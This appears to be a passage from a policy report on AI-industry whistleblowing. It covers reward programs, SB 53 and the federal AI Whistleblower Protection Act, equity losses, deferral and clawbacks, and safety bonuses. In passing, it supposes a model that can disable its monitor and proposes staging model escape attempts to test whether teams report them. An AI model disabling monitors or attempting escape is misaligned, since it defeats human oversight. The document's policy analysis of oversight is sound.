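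Berger and Lee estimate that the probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies, relative to those that state laws already covered. The state laws had reduced it by 11.5 percent, and the effect was larger where whistleblowers could earn more. But they inferred the probability of fraud from patterns in company accounts rather than counting actual frauds, so a company that learned to hide fraud better might also look more honest on this measure.

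*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies the older False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The paper covers more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During that time, three appeals-court decisions made suing more profitable in some parts of the country, so the paper could compare those areas with the rest.

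Where rewards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by 3 percent. If larger rewards had mainly attracted false accusations, we would expect that share to have fallen.

### False tips and bypassed managers

Rewards still create work for the regulator. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, of which about 12,000 came from two people. The SEC can ban anyone who files three frivolous claims for a reward, and it banned five people that year. An AI regulator would probably get fewer tips, but it would need specialists to tell real dangers from disgruntled employees' unfounded theories.

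Another objection is that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government when their manager could have fixed the problem faster. An early version of *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found that whistleblowers had told their company first in only half the cases. But the published version found that this share did not fall when rewards rose. The SEC also encourages internal reporting by paying a larger percentage to people who try it.

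Managers might respond to large rewards by telling their staff less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager finds a defect and must decide whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward is very large, the worker will report the defect to the regulator instead, so the manager keeps quiet and nobody fixes it. The result is theoretical, with no data to support it, but the worry is plausible for AI. A developer could show worrying test results to five executives instead of the 50 engineers who might know what caused them.

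The evidence from existing programs is more favourable than these objections suggest. Spagnolo and Nyreröd reviewed it in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and called it "rather encouraging".

### What it costs to speak up

In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, more than a third of the employees said they had been fired, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation. The researchers also compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues and estimated that speaking up cost them $5,500 to $6,500 a year in income. That estimate is rough because it uses the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost a well-paid job but did not move would appear to have lost nothing.

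The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover the estimated loss for more than 20 years. It would cover much less of what an AI researcher could lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had given him little protection.

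Vested equity normally belongs to the employee, so OpenAI's threat to take it caused outrage. Unvested equity is a less visible problem because employees usually lose it when they leave, even if the company makes no threat.

Suppose an engineer has $3 million in unvested shares and a one in three chance of losing the job, and the shares with it, after reporting a danger. The expected loss is $1 million, about seven times the average reward under the False Claims Act. Reporting anonymously reduces the risk of being fired but doesn't protect the value of the shares. If the report cuts the company's value by 10 percent, the engineer still loses $300,000.

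### What AI employees have now

None of the laws or proposals written for AI employees pays them for reporting.

| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Who can use it? | Does it protect them? | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC program | In force | Anyone with original information about a securities violation | Yes, if they are employees who report to the SEC | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected |
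| False Claims Act | In force | Anyone with evidence of fraud against the federal government | Yes | 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers' employees | Yes | No |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed | Would add contractors and former employees | Yes | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes | No |
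| EU whistleblower directive and AI Office channel | In force | People who learn of a breach through their work | Yes, through national laws | Governments may offer rewards but don't have to |

Under SB 53, any employee can report a violation of the law. But only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, and the danger must meet the law's definition of catastrophic. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this requirement will discourage people from reporting, since it is hard to tell whether a new kind of risk could kill more than 50 people. The law's whistleblower section protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not reports to a newspaper.

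Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, according to the statute as published by FindLaw. This rule would help when the reason for a dismissal is disputed, as it was when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. However, SB 53 might not have covered her concerns, because they were about child safety.

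The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, although the employee can also sue for damages. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate safety. The Governor's expert panel recommended in November that the state protect contractors and former employees, as CalMatters reported.

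The federal bill would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without a threshold of 50 casualties. The bill's remedies include getting the job back, double back pay and damages, according to CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Employees could not sign these rights away. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could still leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI law. Someone who reported a breach of SB 53 would then have to rely on California's weaker remedies.

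Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

The EU's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports about developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Protecting relatives also matters in San Francisco, where LawAI points out that both members of a couple often work in AI. But an engineer employed there under California law may get little practical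 benefit from European protection.

### When no law is broken

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Rewards based on penalties have the same weakness. A researcher who discovers that a model can disable its monitor may have found something very dangerous, but will receive no reward if the company has broken no law and pays no penalty.

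The reward would be small even if the developer had broken SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received the SEC's usual share would get at most $300,000 for each one. The SEC also pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million, so a single violation would not qualify under its rules.

Employees can sometimes use the whistleblower programs that do pay rewards. A developer that lies to investors about its safety testing may have committed securities fraud, and if it lies to a government customer, the False Claims Act may apply. Suppose an agency pays $200 million for a model because the developer invented its test results, and a court finds the model worthless. The developer would owe three times the loss, or $600 million, and the whistleblower could receive $90 million to $180 million. But a developer that tells investors and customers its model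 is dangerous has not defrauded anyone.

A legislature could instead offer a fixed reward, funded by a levy on frontier developers, for information that leads a regulator to order a serious fix. If the engineer with $1 million to lose thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the regulator will order one, the reward would have to exceed $2 million to make reporting financially worthwhile.

It may be cheaper to reduce the employee's expected loss than to offer a larger reward. The law could require a developer to let an employee's shares keep vesting while a regulator or court examines the report, even if the developer has fired the employee. If this reduced the expected loss from $1 million to $200,000, a reward just over $400,000 would be enough. A smaller reward would also give managers less reason to hide information from their staff.

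### Paying managers later

Whistleblowers can help only after someone in the company has cut a corner. Managers' pay can affect the decision to cut it.

Suppose a manager will get a $1 million bonus for releasing a model in June, or $850,000 for finishing the tests first and releasing it in September. Skipping the tests creates a 20 percent chance of a serious incident within three years. If the company pays the bonus immediately, the manager earns more by releasing in June. If it holds the bonus for three years and cancels it after an incident, the June bonus is worth $800,000 on average. The manager will then wait until September, provided the tests remove the risk.

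Holding pay back in this way is called deferral. A company can also demand the money back after paying it, which is called a clawback. Deferral is easier to enforce because the company still has the money.

Banks have the most experience with both. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman Brothers, through cash bonuses and share sales. Both banks collapsed in 2008. British regulators later made banks defer part of their most senior managers' bonuses for as long as seven years, then cut the period to four years in 2025.

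Deferring pay encourages safety only if the deferred pay depends on safety. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives matched shareholders' interests more closely, and some evidence that they did worse, although the chief executives lost a lot of money on their own shares. Employees at AI companies already have much of their pay deferred as unvested equity. But that equity rewards them for raising the company's value, and it falls after an accident only to the extent that investors expect the company to suffer. To make deferral encourage safety, a developer would have to cancel some of the deferred pay after a serious incident, even if its share price kept rising.

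Clawbacks depend on whether directors are willing to use them. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank cancelled or took back about $69 million from its former chief executive and $67 million from the head of the division responsible, but only after regulators made the scandal public in 2016, years after the practice began.

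Since 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to recover executives' excess bonuses after correcting certain accounting errors, even if the executives did nothing wrong. Like strict liability, this gives executives a reason to look for mistakes, including other people's. No similar US rule covers an AI developer's safety failures, and the EU Code leaves the details of staff incentives to the company.

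### Bonuses for a good safety record

A company can also pay managers directly for safety, but then it needs a way to measure it. Heavy industry has often used the number of recorded injuries, which employees can reduce by leaving injuries unrecorded. In 2006, California's State Auditor concluded that a San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge contractor that paid crews bonuses for working without recorded injuries might have failed to report some.

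Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed workers at industrial plants whose managers were aiming for no reported injuries. Fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 percent said they had lost work time or needed lighter duties because of one. Fear of reprisal and a belief that pain was part of the job also contributed to underreporting, so the target can't explain all of it. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research in 2012 and found only two studies that had tested whether safety incentives affected reporting. Neither found an effect, although several experts thought bonuses for low injury rates discouraged reporting, so the danger is plausible but its size is uncertain.

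Injury counts can also miss the worst risks even when everyone reports honestly. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. The company told shareholders that 2010 had still been its best year for safety, based on its rate of incidents and their potential severity. It paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. After public criticism, several of them gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. Common small accidents dominated the safety measure, so it gave executives little reason to worry about a rare explosion.

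Some AI developers have begun to link pay or promotion to safety. After serious breaches of its own systems, Microsoft announced in 2024 that one-third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses would depend on the board's assessment of their cybersecurity work. This doesn't directly cover whether AI models behave safely. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs are more relevant, because they count the safety case in the responsible leader's performance review. But the review leaves a lot of room for judgment, so a leader with a weak safety case and a successful model might still do well. No frontier developer appears to have published a formula that ties executives' pay to the safety of its models.

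A bonus for few safety incidents would have the same problem as injury counts. If a team of ten would share $500,000 for a quarter without a recorded escape attempt, each person would lose $50,000 by recording one. Paying for every report would produce many trivial ones. A developer could instead have an outside evaluator stage 20 escape attempts during the quarter, without warning, and pay the team according to how many it reported and how quickly. The team would gain nothing by hiding an incident, and because it couldn't be sure which attempts were staged, the safest way to earn the bonus would be to report them all.
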